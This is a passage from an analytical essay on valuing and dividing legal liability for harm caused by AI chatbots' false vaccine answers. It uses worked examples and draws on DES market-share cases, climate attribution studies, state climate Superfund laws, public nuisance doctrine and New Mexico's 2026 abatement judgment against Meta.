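The value people say they place on a vaccine can fall well short of its benefits. In *How Undervalued is the Covid-19 Vaccine*, Carlin, Dixon and colleagues (2022) asked people early in the vaccination campaign to choose between hypothetical options. Their choices valued the vaccine far below what its life-saving effect would imply. They may have been misinformed, worried about side effects, or at low personal risk. Whatever the reason, an assessor who used those values to price a missed vaccination would get a low figure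 partly because the public underrated the vaccine.

Researchers could survey people before a claim reaches them, or in a region where it has not spread. They could also ask about reliability in general instead of the specific claim, since nearly everyone wants accurate answers about medicines. But respondents will then have different ideas of what they would be paying for. One household votes for the programme because it expects auditors to remove claims that vaccines cause autism, while its neighbour votes for it hoping they will remove claims that vaccines don't. Adding together what the two households would pay gives a value for a programme that nobody could run, because it would have to meet both expectations.

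A damage function avoids this problem by valuing illness and death, which believers and doubters both want to avoid. But the assessor, rather than the person affected, then decides that the vaccine was worth having. Few people will object to that where the medical evidence is strong. On unsettled questions, such as whether supplements help with sleep, the assessor has no authority to make that decision and should probably claim only for money spent and time lost.

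### The larger figure is the less certain one

In the invented example, suppose news of the false vaccine answers makes people trust health information less, including accurate information. According to a survey, each of the region's 1.6 million households would pay $5 to prevent this. The loss comes to $8 million, nearly 27 times the $300,000 for missed vaccinations. Changing one input at a time gives the following totals.

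| Input | Total |
|---|---|
| **Missed vaccinations** | |
| As first worked | $300,000 |
| Search engines would have misled 4% of people anyway | $60,000 |
| Vaccination falls by 0.8 points, not 2 | $120,000 |
| Each missed vaccination costs $1,000 | $1 million |
| **Lost trust** | |
| As first worked | $8 million |
| One household in ten would pay $5 and the rest nothing | $800,000 |
| Each household would pay $1 | $1.6 million |
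| Each household would pay $20 | $32 million |

The 0.8 points is probably more realistic than 2, since it is roughly what the Facebook research implies for false claims about the vaccine.

The total for missed vaccinations varies 17-fold in the table and the total for trust 40-fold, but other inputs would give other ranges. How far evidence could narrow these ranges matters more. Fact-checking a random sample of 2,000 answers would place a 5% error rate between about 4% and 6%. A large experiment could do something similar for the change in behaviour, and putting questions to a search engine would establish the baseline. The $5 figure has no outside check, because nobody can observe what households really pay for trust in health information. A second survey could only be compared with the first.

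The sums of money involved make this worse, because an error of 19 cents in the $5 would move the trust total by $300,000, as much as the whole estimate for missed vaccinations. The Deepwater Horizon survey, after years of preparation and thousands of interviews, had a standard error of about 4.5%. The same percentage error here would be 22 cents per household, or $360,000 in total, before allowing for hypothetical bias or for people who were voting against technology companies.

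The trust figure may also stay the same when the developer's behavior changes. If a developer halves its rate of false answers, the damage from missed vaccinations falls from $300,000 to $150,000. Households surveyed might still offer $5 each, just as people offered the same amount for 2,000 birds as for 200,000. A developer that had to pay $8 million either way would have no financial reason to improve.

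Which of the two figures is larger can depend on the disease. The $300 is for a disease that rarely kills. If the vaccine were for COVID-19 in 2021, the Canadian ratios would imply about one death among the 1,000 people who missed it, and valuing that death at $10 million would bring the total to around $12 million. Most of the uncertainty would then come from the value placed on a life and from whether a group that small happened to include a death.

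An assessor also should not add the $300,000 and the $8 million without checking what the households had in mind. If they were thinking of unvaccinated neighbours when they voted, the $8 million already includes some of the cost of the missed vaccinations. It is safer to report the two figures separately, each with its range, and to base the claim for trust on its own evidence.

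## Dividing the harm among developers, deployers, platforms and users

In the invented vaccine example, 50,000 false answers caused $300,000 of damage, or $6 each. Suppose two companies gave those answers. Developer A answered 600,000 of the million questions and got 3% wrong, producing 18,000 false answers. Developer B answered 400,000 and got 8% wrong, producing 32,000. The rules that courts and legislatures use to turn such numbers into shares would give the two companies very different bills.

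### Whether a company caused the harm at all

A plaintiff ordinarily has to show that her injury would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct. An experiment can show this for a population, as with the 1,000 missed vaccinations among the 50,000 people who got a false answer, but it is much harder to show for one person. If 30% of the 50,000 would have skipped the vaccine anyway, 16,000 end up unvaccinated, and the chance that any one of them skipped it because of the false answer is about 6%. Civil courts usually ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the injury, so all 16,000 would lose if they sued individually, including the 1,000 who would otherwise have been vaccinated. A health department suing over the cost of an outbreak would not need to identify those 1,000.

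The but-for test also depends on what people would have done without the chatbots. If they would have used search engines that misled 4% of them, A's users would have seen 24,000 false results instead of 18,000, and B's users 16,000 instead of 32,000. Against that baseline, A prevented $36,000 of damage and B caused $96,000. An assessor who divides the net total of $60,000 between them will charge B too little.

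The but-for test sometimes excuses everyone. If two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, neither fire is a but-for cause. Many American courts therefore ask whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm. This second test would cover a reader who got the same false warning from two chatbots and would have believed either one. But it only determines who is liable, not how to divide the damages or how small a contribution is too small to count.

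Under joint and several liability, the plaintiff can collect the full amount from any one of the wrongdoers, who must then try to recover the others' shares. A could be made to pay all $300,000, including $192,000 for B's false answers. This protects victims when B is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, but it makes a careful company pay for a careless one that has no money. The rule makes most sense when nobody can divide the harm.

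### When nobody can tell whose product it was

A developer's logs can show what its chatbot told each user. But once someone pastes an answer into a blog or a leaflet, it may be impossible to tell which model wrote it unless the text carries a watermark. The Supreme Court of California faced a similar problem in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell had a malignant tumour that she blamed on DES, a synthetic hormone her mother had taken to prevent miscarriage. She could not find out which company had made her mother's pills, because about 200 companies had made DES, pharmacists used whatever brand was in stock, and the cancers linked to it took ten years or more to appear.

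An earlier Californian case, Summers v. Tice, offered one possible solution. Two hunters had carelessly fired towards a man, one shot hit his eye, and nobody could tell who had fired it. The court held each hunter liable for the whole injury unless he could prove the shot wasn't his. But both hunters were in court, whereas Sindell's appeal involved only five of 200 companies, and the one that made the pills might not be among them.

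The court also rejected two other grounds for holding each company liable for the whole injury. The companies had relied on one another's tests and copied one another's marketing, but the court considered this common industry practice, not a joint plan. A federal court had suggested that six makers of blasting caps could share liability for an industry-wide safety standard, but the California court thought it unfair to apply this to 200 drug companies whose standards came largely from the government. AI developers also borrow one another's methods, so the court's reasoning about copying would probably protect them too.

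Instead, the court created market-share liability. If the plaintiff sues companies that together sold a substantial share of the drug, each pays a share of her damages equal to its share of sales, unless it proves that it could not have made the pills. One company had already left the case by showing that it made no DES until after Sindell was born. A company with 20% of the market pays 20% of the damages in every case. Over many cases, this should total about the same as paying in full for the 20% of injuries it caused.

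Justice Richardson objected in his dissent that a company might have to pay even though it had probably played no part in the plaintiff's injury, and that the majority had not defined "substantial". The Supreme Court of California later decided that one maker's 10% share of national sales was not substantial. In 1988 it added that each company owes only its own share, even if the plaintiff recovers less than her full loss.

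Market-share liability works for the drug DES because every company used the same formula. One company's pills were as dangerous as another's, so a company's share of sales was a good estimate of its share of the injuries. Chatbots differ in accuracy, so market share is a less reliable guide to their share of the harm. Chatbot A answered 60% of the vaccine questions but gave only 36% of the false answers.

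Courts also have less need to estimate each developer's share when the harm comes from private chats. The drug companies sold to wholesalers and kept no records of who took their pills, but chatbot developers often keep logs. A court could charge each developer by market share unless it can prove from its logs that it contributed less. A would save $72,000 by opening its logs. B would rather keep its own closed, but if an independent audit had already put the total at 50,000 false answers, the court could subtract A's 18,000 to get B's 32,000.

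### What each rule rewards

| Rule | A owes | B owes |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | up to $300,000 | up to $300,000 |
| Share of questions answered | $180,000 | $120,000 |
| Share of false answers | $108,000 | $192,000 |
| Errors above an achievable 3% | $0 | $120,000 |

Dividing the damage by market share gives companies only a weak reason to improve. If B cut its error rate from 8% to 3%, the damage would fall by $120,000, but B's bill would fall by only $48,000. The other $72,000 would come off A's bill, though A had done nothing. The rule also penalises an accurate company for growing. With error rates unchanged, if 100,000 of B's questions went to A instead, the damage would fall by $30,000 but A's bill would rise by $9,000.

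Charging by false answers gives B the full $120,000 for the same improvement. It also makes A pay $108,000 for errors that perhaps no company yet knows how to avoid. An economist would see nothing wrong with that, because those errors harm the public however careful A has been. The main drawback is that a company can also reduce its bill by having its chatbot refuse to answer. A company whose chatbot declined every vaccine question would owe nothing, even if users then turned to a less accurate source.

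Charging only for errors above an achievable rate comes closest to a negligence rule, since it penalises a company for doing worse than it could have. A owes nothing, so the public is left with $180,000 of damage, and A has no financial reason to cut its error rate from 3% to 2%. B owes $120,000, the same as under the market-share rule, but it could avoid this charge entirely by matching A's error rate.

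What each company owes then depends on the threshold. At 2%, A would owe $36,000 and B $144,000, while at 4% A would owe nothing and B $96,000. A competitor's error rate is a reasonable threshold because someone has achieved it, but both companies' error rates must be measured on the same questions. B's users might ask more about rare side effects, and A might also get 8% of those questions wrong.

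Sampling error also affects the bill. If fact-checkers mark 2,000 of B's answers and find 8% false, the true rate could be from about 6.8% to 9.2%. B's bill for false answers above the 3% threshold would then be between $91,000 and $149,000.

### How climate researchers trace harm to one company

Researchers have gone furthest in measuring each company's contribution to a diffuse harm in the case of oil, coal and gas. Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, estimated how much income the world lost between 1991 and 2020 because of extreme heat caused by each of 111 producers. They removed one company at a time, as follows:

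1. They took the company's emissions, including those from burning the fuel it sold, from a public database built on production records.
2. They subtracted those emissions from the world total and ran a simple climate model more than 1,000 times, with different settings, to see how much cooler the world would have been.
3. They used known patterns between global and local temperatures to estimate the change in each region's five hottest days of the year.
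4. They used a damage function based on past economic data to turn the change in heat into lost income.

Chevron's emissions account for about 0.025°C of the more than 1°C of warming by 2020. They also account for $1.98 trillion in lost income (range $0.79 trillion to $3.57 trillion), while the 111 producers together account for $28 trillion. Estimates for single events are less certain. Chevron's estimated effect on Russia through the 2010 heatwave ranges from a loss of $7.7 billion to a gain of $1 billion.

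Global losses rose almost in proportion to emissions, by $834 billion for each percentage point of the world's emissions since 1850. A company's share of emissions is therefore a fair guide to its share of the global loss, though Callahan and Mankin warn that it may not match the company's share of a particular injury. A company responsible for 5% of emissions would account for $4.2 trillion in losses if the count began in 1850, but $2.5 trillion if it began in 1990, around the time scientists reached a consensus on climate change. An assessor of chatbots must similarly decide whether to count errors from before the developer could have known about them.

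Insurance Journal's *Scientists Tally Oil Majors’ Climate Damage With Eye to Legal Liability* (2025) reported that no climate lawsuit in the world had yet produced liability damages, even though attribution had improved. Some plaintiffs avoid dividing the harm. Callahan and Mankin quote a complaint in which towns in Puerto Rico call the oil companies "more than a substantial cause, jointly and severally", of the 2017 hurricanes.

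### The Vermont and New York laws

Vermont and New York passed laws in 2024 that charge fossil fuel producers without a lawsuit over each injury. New York's law would raise $75 billion over 25 years for flood protection and similar work. According to *New York appeals climate Superfund rulings* (2026), the law applies to companies responsible for more than a billion tons of emissions from 2000 to 2024. Each company pays in proportion to its share of the emissions counted, and the state does not have to prove fault. A company with a 4% share would owe $3 billion.

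Two federal judges have ruled against New York's law, and the state is appealing. The first judge found on 31 August 2026 that the law would in effect regulate emissions, which the federal Clean Air Act does not leave to New York, and would interfere in foreign affairs (Drugmand, 2026, *Court Deals A Blow To New York's Climate Superfund Law*). The second judge ruled on 23 September (Jones, 2026, *Climate Superfund Ruling Limits New York Law*). Vermont's law, which does not specify a total, faces a federal lawsuit on the same grounds. That case was still open on 31 August, according to the Justice Department's *New York Judge Blocks State of New York’s Unconstitutional Climate Superfund Act* (2026).

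The US Supreme Court may settle for every state whether local governments can sue fossil fuel producers over climate damage. It heard Suncor v. Boulder County, which raises that question, on 5 October, and ABC News' *Justices divided over climate change case and liability for oil producers* (2026) describes the justices as searching for consensus. Winters (2026), in *States want to make Big Oil pay for climate harm*, writes that a decision may not come until spring and could nullify all such state efforts.

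The New York rulings were about the limits of state power, not whether a state can calculate a company's share, so they leave open whether charging companies by their measured contribution is sound. The method has more basic problems when applied to information.

### What the climate method has that information lacks

Callahan and Mankin could estimate each company's emissions by multiplying its publicly recorded production by a standard emission factor. There is no public record of how many answers each chatbot gives, and no standard factor for converting answers into errors, because the error rate varies by question and over time. False answers also differ in how much harm they do, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whichever company emits it. A thousand false answers about measles given to parents of infants might do more damage than ten thousand given to pensioners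 who had measles as children.

There is also no counterpart to the climate model for simulating 2026 without one chatbot and estimating how much higher trust in the news would have been. Dividing the $8 million estimate for lost trust in proportion to false answers would assume that every false answer reduces trust equally, including those that nobody noticed.

Removing a company from the calculation also raises the question of what its customers would have done instead. Callahan and Mankin hold everything else constant, including the oil trade, so they do not consider whether a rival would have sold the oil that Chevron did not. With chatbots, the answer can reverse the result. If A closed and all its users went to B, the number of false answers would rise from 50,000 to 80,000. If B closed and its users went to A, the number would fall to 30,000.

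Callahan and Mankin also leave out the benefits of fossil fuels. They argue that these benefits do not excuse the damage, just as a medicine's benefits do not excuse a manufacturer that fails to warn of side effects. The argument is less convincing for chatbots when the harm is that people know less. A gave 582,000 correct answers about the vaccine, and some of them will have persuaded people to have it.

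### Misuse, altered products and amplification

Unlike users who want accurate answers, someone who asks a chatbot for a false article and publishes it intends to deceive, so he bears the main responsibility. The model's contribution is the extra harm it made possible. If his articles would have had 20,000 views without AI and had 50,000 with it, the developer helped to cause at most 30,000 of those views. Even that figure is too high if he could have used another model to produce the same articles.

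American law can also hold a helper liable. Under a rule that the Supreme Court of California considered in the DES case, this applies to someone who knows that another person is doing wrong and gives them "substantial assistance". A developer seldom knows what a particular user is planning, but it might if its filters have repeatedly flagged that user's account. People who repeat a rumour in a question because they believe it are not misusing the chatbot, and the false answers they receive belong in the developer's count.

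Deployers can make a model less accurate, for example by turning off its web search or instructing it never to sound unsure. An assessor can measure this effect by asking the finished product and the model with its original settings the same questions. If all of B's answers came through a health app that got 8% wrong, while B's model alone got 6% wrong, the deployer would be responsible for 8,000 false answers ($48,000) and B for the other 24,000 ($144,000). B might also owe some of the deployer's share if it knew that customers often made this change and did nothing to stop them.

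Platforms' share of the harm is harder to separate from developers' because their effects multiply. A user could post a false chatbot answer that 1,000 followers would ordinarily see, but that the platform's recommendation system shows to 50,000 people. Removing the chatbot's answer would prevent all 50,000 views, and removing only the recommendations would prevent 49,000. Adding the two contributions gives 99,000 views, nearly twice the actual number.

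The Shapley value, a method from game theory, makes such shares add up to the total by averaging what each party adds over every order in which the parties could join. If the developer comes first, it adds 1,000 views and the platform then adds 49,000. If the platform comes first, it adds nothing and the developer then adds 50,000. The averages are 25,500 views for the developer and 24,500 for the platform. This split follows a convention and does not establish who was to blame. Counting the user who posted the answer as a third party would reduce both shares.

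### Open-weight models

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so anyone can download and run the model. The developer then has no logs of what people ask, cannot send corrections, and cannot stop users from retraining the model to remove its safeguards. Download counts are a poor measure of market share because a single copy may go unused or serve a million people.

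The makers of the drug DES could be held liable even though, like developers of open-weight models, they did not know the final users or deal with them directly. But they at least knew how much they had sold, and nobody had altered the pills afterwards. For an open-weight model, it makes sense to judge the developer on the version it released, including how often that version was wrong and how easily others could remove its safeguards. Outsiders can test both without the developer's permission, which they often cannot do with a closed model. Companies that run the model for large numbers of people can keep logs, so an assessor can treat them like any other deployer.

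Some false answers will still come from private copies that nobody can trace. If a tenth of the false answers in the example came from such copies, nobody could be identified to pay for $30,000 of the damage. Under joint and several liability, A and B might have to cover that amount, but if each company owed only its own share, the public would bear the loss. Making the model's developer pay the full $30,000 would ignore any changes users had made to the model since its release.

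### Who could prevent the harm most cheaply

An assessor can ask who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost, instead of who caused it. Making that party pay gives it a reason to prevent such harm. The DES judges argued that a manufacturer is in the best position to discover and guard against defects, and that it can insure against the cost of harm and spread that cost among its customers.

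The same is usually true of the developer in a case like B's. If B could cut its error rate to 3% by spending $40,000 on better sources, it would prevent $120,000 of damage. If its 400,000 users checked every answer themselves, at $1 of time per user, that would cost $400,000, more than twice the damage B's errors cause. Users can prevent harm more cheaply only when the answer depends on something they alone know, such as whether they are pregnant when they ask if a vaccine is safe.

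*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts about 24 risks, including false information. Across the risks as a whole, the experts considered developers of general-purpose AI and governments most responsible for acting, and users and the public most vulnerable. The survey's definition of responsibility covers who can act, who ought to, and whose failure to act lets the harm happen. The survey records opinions and does not measure what prevention would cost.

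Another party can sometimes prevent the harm more easily than the developer. A health app that turned off web search can turn it back on at almost no cost. A platform can stop recommending a false post within minutes, whereas the developer may not know that the post exists. Once an open-weight model has been released, only the people running a retrained version can prevent the harm from that version.

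When the developer and deployer have a contract, a court does not have to assign liability between them perfectly. If B has to pay but the health app could fix the problem for less, B can require the fix as a condition of sale or charge the app more until it complies. Users and bystanders have no such bargaining power, which is a reason to make one of the companies pay initially. Bargaining works less well for open-weight models, because a developer that gives its model away may not know whom to bargain with.

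## Public nuisance law and how courts have used it

Public nuisance law lets a state or city sue over a harm to its whole population without working out which person suffered which part of it. American governments have used it against companies that made or sold tobacco, guns, lead paint and opioids, with mixed results. In August 2026 a New Mexico judge applied it to Facebook and Instagram. He faced problems that would also arise in assessing the harm from false AI answers, such as the harm having several causes and many companies contributing to it.

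### From blocked roads to a general definition

Public nuisance began in medieval England, where the Crown used it to clear obstructions from public roads and waterways. In the eighteenth century the jurist William Blackstone defined the offence as doing something "to the annoyance of all the king's subjects". In *The Perils and Promise of Public Nuisance*, the law professor Leslie Kendrick quotes a list of things that have at some time counted as public nuisances, including keeping a tiger in a pen beside the highway, selling unsound meat, importing Irish cattle and making obscene telephone calls.

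English law treats public nuisance as a crime. In the United States, judges lost the power to create crimes, so the states wrote public nuisance into statutes. Legislatures also labeled specific things public nuisances to tell prosecutors what to act against, such as gunpowder stores in cities and black currant bushes, which carry a disease that kills pine trees.

The modern definition of public nuisance comes from the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars that publishes summaries of the law called Restatements. In *The New Public Nuisance* (2023), law professor Thomas Merrill describes how the wording came about. William Prosser, who was drafting the second Restatement of torts (civil wrongs), defined public nuisance as a "criminal interference" with a public right. When some members objected that this was too narrow, he produced extensive research showing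 that nobody could bring a claim unless the conduct was a crime. The members still rejected his definition. Prosser resigned, and his successor replaced "criminal" with "unreasonable".

Section 821B of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, published in 1979, defines a public nuisance as "an unreasonable interference with a right common to the general public". Prosser's earlier version required a crime, which a company could have looked up, but under the published definition a company may not know whether its conduct was unreasonable until a judge decides. A Restatement is not itself law, but courts in many states, including New Mexico, have adopted this definition.

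### What a plaintiff has to prove

A public right is one that belongs to everyone, and the Restatement illustrates it with a polluted stream. Pollution that only stops 50 or 100 landowners from using the water on their own land is not a public nuisance for that reason alone. It becomes one if it closes a public beach, or kills the fish in a navigable river so that nobody can fish there. The number of people harmed matters less than the kind of right they have lost, so a long list of individual injuries may not be enough to establish a public nuisance.

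Section 821B lists three circumstances that can make an interference unreasonable: it significantly affects public health, safety, peace, comfort or convenience; a statute or regulation already prohibits the conduct; or the conduct is continuing or has lasting effects, and the defendant knows or should know that it significantly affects a public right. Some states add requirements. California's courts required proof that lead paint companies actually knew of the danger, and New Mexico's nuisance statute covers only someone who acts "knowingly" and "without lawful authority".

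The plaintiff must also show that the defendant caused the nuisance, usually by being a substantial factor in it. Some courts also require that the defendant controlled the thing that did the harm when the harm occurred. The Supreme Court of Rhode Island relied partly on that rule in 2008 when it overturned a verdict against lead paint makers, who had no control over old paint in other people's houses. It also held that a child's right not to be poisoned at home belongs to the child, not to the general public.

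### Who may sue, and for what

State attorneys general, counties and cities bring most public nuisance suits on behalf of residents. A private person who wants damages must show a "special injury", harm different in kind from what everyone else suffered. For example, a driver who takes a detour around a blocked road has no claim, but one who crashes into the obstruction does. The rule is meant to prevent many separate lawsuits over small losses that a single public action could address.

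Courts apply this rule strictly. In 2001 New York's highest court rejected claims by Manhattan businesses that had lost trade when a construction collapse closed the streets around them, because the whole neighbourhood had suffered the same kind of loss. A federal appeals court also rejected a claim by hospitals for the cost of treating smokers who could not pay. The buyers of useless blue-light glasses would probably fail too. Someone who fell seriously ill after following a false answer would have a better chance.

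Damages compensate for past losses, while abatement addresses continuing harm. In the vaccine example, the cost of containing last winter's outbreak would count as damages, and the cost of correcting false answers that people still believe would count as abatement. A California appeals court has said that a government suing on the public's behalf cannot recover what it has already spent on repairs. New Mexico's nuisance statute provides only for abatement, but it lets any citizen bring the case in the state's name.

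Kendrick suggests that a government's own spending on a crisis might count as a special injury, which would let it claim damages as well. Merrill disagrees, because hospitals, insurers, employers and families also suffer the same kind of loss. A federal court took a middle position in a 2004 case about contaminated groundwater in New Mexico. It held that the state could recover damages only for a loss of its own, separate from the injury to the public's interest in the water.

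An assessor therefore needs to know which remedy the plaintiff wants before choosing what to measure. A damage function gives the losses so far. To order abatement, a court needs a repair plan, its cost, and evidence that the plan addresses harm the defendant helped cause.

Abatement used to mean an order to stop, but obeying such an order can be expensive. In 1974 New Mexico's highest court upheld an order requiring the city of Hobbs to install water lines and connect customers for free, because the city's sewage plant had contaminated the groundwater that fed nearby wells. More recently, courts have made defendants pay into a fund that finances the repairs. The defendant pays, as with damages, but the government must spend the money on the problem.

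### Lead paint and opioids

The leading case on abatement funds is *People v. ConAgra*, which ten California cities and counties brought against lead paint makers. In 2017 an appeals court upheld the liability of three companies because they or their predecessors had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. The companies argued that each should be liable only for its own contribution. The court replied that "proportionality is not a causation issue" and held them jointly liable for the fund.

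The court limited the fund to houses built before 1951 because it found too little evidence that the companies had promoted lead paint for interiors after that. This cut the fund from $1.15 billion to about $409 million, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019.

Paint makers won most of the other cases, including those in Rhode Island, New Jersey, Illinois and Wisconsin. Missouri's highest court required St. Louis to identify whose paint was on the walls in question and did not accept market share as a substitute. ConAgra is therefore a useful precedent for a government, but far from the general rule.

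In the 1990s, states sued tobacco companies to recover what they had spent on treating smokers, and the companies agreed to pay $246 billion. The settlements left the public nuisance theory largely untested, but they encouraged governments to try it on other products. Every state and thousands of local governments later sued companies that made or sold opioid painkillers.

Oklahoma's opioid case was the first to reach trial. In 2019 a judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $572 million for abatement, then reduced this to $465 million to correct a calculation error. Johnson & Johnson appealed, and the state asked for 20 times as much. In 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court decided that the company owed nothing under nuisance law. It reasoned that selling a product rarely interferes with a public right, that a manufacturer loses control of a product once it is sold, and that the state's theory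 could leave manufacturers liable for their products forever.

By then, according to Kendrick, two other drug companies had settled identical claims by Oklahoma, Purdue for $270 million and Teva for $85 million. Both paid over a legal theory that the state's highest court later rejected. Settlements are therefore weak evidence of what the law requires, because they also reflect the cost and risk of a trial.

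Ohio's courts have moved in the opposite direction from California's. In 2002 the Ohio Supreme Court allowed Cincinnati to bring a nuisance claim against gun makers. The legislature then amended the state's product liability law to abolish nuisance claims over the sale of products. Two counties still won about $650 million from the pharmacy chains CVS, Walgreens and Walmart for their part in the opioid crisis. The counties argued that the amendment barred claims for damages but not for abatement. In December 2024 the Ohio Supreme Court rejected that argument and held that the legislature had abolished both.

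West Virginia's highest court declined in 2025 to say whether the state's nuisance law covers opioid distribution, which left a federal appeals court to predict the answer. The appeals court revived a case by the city of Huntington and its county against three distributors, and concluded that abatement could include paying to eliminate the harm. The American Law Institute, however, now rejects public nuisance liability for products in its third Restatement. The same conduct could therefore lead to a large abatement fund in one state and a dismissed case in another, so an assessor should check the state's law before estimating what a defendant might owe.

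### New Mexico's case against Meta

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, in December 2023. In March 2026 a jury found that the company had committed 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million. Chief Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard the nuisance claim without a jury and decided it on 6 August in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026).

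Biedscheid found that Meta had designed its platforms to keep people using them, through features such as push notifications, endless scrolling and visible "like" counts. Witnesses described a 2018 internal report that called several such features "addictive-like". The recommendation system also suggested children's accounts to adults who already followed other children. Meta found in a 2019 internal study that teenagers made up 26% of the people its system recommended to "groomers", adults who try to win children's trust to abuse them.

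Meta argued that its platforms were private services and that any injuries were to individual users. Biedscheid replied that the harm spreads from the platforms into schools, hospitals and police work. The state's evidence included testimony that every school superintendent in New Mexico had reported problems with social media, and that children in mental health crises slept in emergency room hallways while waiting for a psychiatric bed. About 75% of Meta's reports of suspected child abuse material required a warrant because no employee had reviewed them first, which took up police and judges' time.

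He also held that an activity can be a public nuisance by endangering a community's health, even if it does not affect any shared place or resource. He relied on a 1940 New Mexico Supreme Court decision that treated the unskilled practice of medicine as a public nuisance. A state suing over chatbots' false health answers would surely cite the same decision.

Meta's lawyers compared the case to one against a polluting factory, and this comparison shaped the rest of the judgment. They said a court could order the factory to stop its emissions and cure the existing harm, but could not close it, obstruct production, or make the owner treat unrelated illnesses well into the future. Biedscheid agreed and applied the comparison to Meta, treating the platforms as the factory, the posts and advertisements as its product, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as its pollution.

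### The 21% estimate

Zachary Ward, an expert in health science and statistical modelling, estimated how much of the harm came from social media. He analysed a 2023 survey of New Mexico schoolchildren, adjusted for other influences the survey covered, and reviewed medical studies. He concluded that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health concern they would not have had without social media. These children made up 21% of those with at least one concern.

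The 21% is an attributable fraction. To see how it fits with the one in ten, take 1,000 children, 480 of whom have a mental health concern. If 380 would have had one without social media, the other 100 are due to it:

*attributable fraction = (480 − 380) ÷ 480 = 21%*

The 480 is a count, but the 380 is an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. Researchers make this estimate by comparing children who differ in social media use but are as similar as possible in other ways. If heavy users were already unhappier for reasons the survey missed, the true baseline is higher than 380. If it were 430, for example, the fraction would be about 10%.

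Ward's fraction was 26% for symptoms of depression, 20% for anxiety, 15% for sleeping less than eight hours and 40% for disordered eating among middle school pupils. Anyone assessing harm from misinformation should expect similar variation, since a false answer may change some decisions much more than others.

Three of Meta's experts said that scientific studies do not definitively show that social media causes mental health harm. Biedscheid considered their approach too restrictive and weighed the evidence as a whole, including testimony that most studies following teenagers over time found that social media use led to depression, and that people in experiments felt better after giving it up. He added that, even without Ward's percentages, it was highly probable that Meta's practices would increase anxiety, depression and lack of sleep. The 21% figure helped the state, but he might well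 have ruled the same way without it.

The estimate is also limited because it covers all social media. If Meta were responsible for a hypothetical 30% of that harm, it would account for the concern in about 6% of the affected children (0.21 × 0.3). The state needed separate evidence about Meta, and much of it came from teachers and doctors who said Instagram caused more trouble than other platforms.

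### Other companies and other causes

Biedscheid found that Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube and X shared responsibility for the harm. In 2024, 73% of American teenagers used YouTube daily and 57% used TikTok daily, compared with 50% for Instagram and 20% for Facebook. Snapchat was the main platform for sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish sexual images of a child. New Mexico's children also face poverty, violence and a shortage of mental health care.

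Biedscheid held that none of this excused Meta. He followed ConAgra in holding that a company can be liable for a nuisance that others helped create. To account for the other hardships in children's lives, he borrowed a rule from injury law that makes a defendant liable for the harm it causes even when the victim is unusually easy to hurt.

However, the judge ordered Meta to abate the nuisance only "to the extent of its contribution", whereas the paint companies in ConAgra were jointly liable for the whole fund. Meta had not offered a way to divide the harm, but he reduced the amount on grounds of fairness. Other companies' contributions therefore reduced what Meta owed but did not affect whether it was liable. The rest of the repair plan is unfunded unless the state obtains money from those companies or pays for it itself.

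### How $3.7 billion became $567 million

The state had asked for $3.7 billion to carry out a 15-year plan by Dana Weiner, an expert in child welfare. Biedscheid shortened the plan to five years because a longer one would treat harm that did not yet exist. He excluded new hospitals and clinics from the plan, and cut most parts of the budget to reflect Meta's market share. Some work, such as planning and training, would mostly happen at the start. That left $567 million, of which $420 million is for treatment, $90 million for screening, $33 million for prevention, $15 million for referrals and $9 million for running and evaluating the programme.

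The New Mexico First Judicial District Court did not publish the calculation or the market share behind these amounts, so outsiders can only work backwards from them. If the state's plan had cost the same every year, five years would have cost $1.23 billion, and $567 million is 46% of that. That percentage is not necessarily Meta's share, because it also reflects the buildings the court left out and any difference in cost between early and later years.

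Market share could also mean several things. Adding the daily use figures for YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and Facebook gives Meta 70 points out of 200, or 35%. The result would be different if the judge had counted hours, included Snapchat, or given more weight to the platforms that do more harm. At 35% of $1.23 billion, the fund would have been about $432 million. An assessor who proposes a fund should set out the steps so that a court can change one without having to guess the others:

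*fund = yearly cost of repair × years × defendant's share*

When costs vary from year to year, she should work out each year separately and add them up.

### The design changes he refused

New Mexico also wanted to change how the platforms work. Hendrix (2026), in *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*, reports that Torrez sought to make Meta remove features such as endless scrolling and autoplaying videos. Biedscheid agreed that these features encourage harmful use but did not order Meta to remove them. He also refused or limited several other requests.

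| The state's request | The judge's decision | His main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Remove endless scrolling and autoplay | Refused | They affect how content appears, and rivals use them too |
| Change the recommendation algorithms | Refused | The request was vague and would alter how content appears |
| Strict age checks | Refused, but Meta must improve its own methods | Federal privacy law limits collecting data from children under 13, and users would move to rivals |
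| End encrypted messaging | Refused for Facebook; Instagram must not bring it back | Few teenagers in the state use Facebook, and encryption protects privacy |
| Appoint a child safety monitor | Refused | The state gave no clear standards to monitor |

The First Amendment's protection of speech influenced these decisions, as did Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally shields online services from liability for what their users post. Biedscheid ruled that Section 230 did not block the nuisance claim, because it was about the platforms' design. But he thought orders about scrolling or recommendations might violate both protections, since these features determine which posts people see and how.

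Biedscheid was more willing to regulate features less connected to content. Meta must stop most notifications to users under 18 at night and during school hours, hide "like" counts from them by default, and limit them to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram. It must also prevent them from having romantic or sexual conversations with its AI chatbots. Meta had said it was surprised that people did not use the chatbots as instructed, but Biedscheid held that it should have expected this of teenagers and other users.

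His other concern was that only Meta was in court. A restriction that applied to Meta alone could send teenagers to its competitors, where they might be no safer, and could damage the company as closing a factory would. He repeatedly said that rules for the whole industry should come from legislators or regulators. The same difficulty arises when a careful chatbot developer closes and its users move to a less accurate chatbot.

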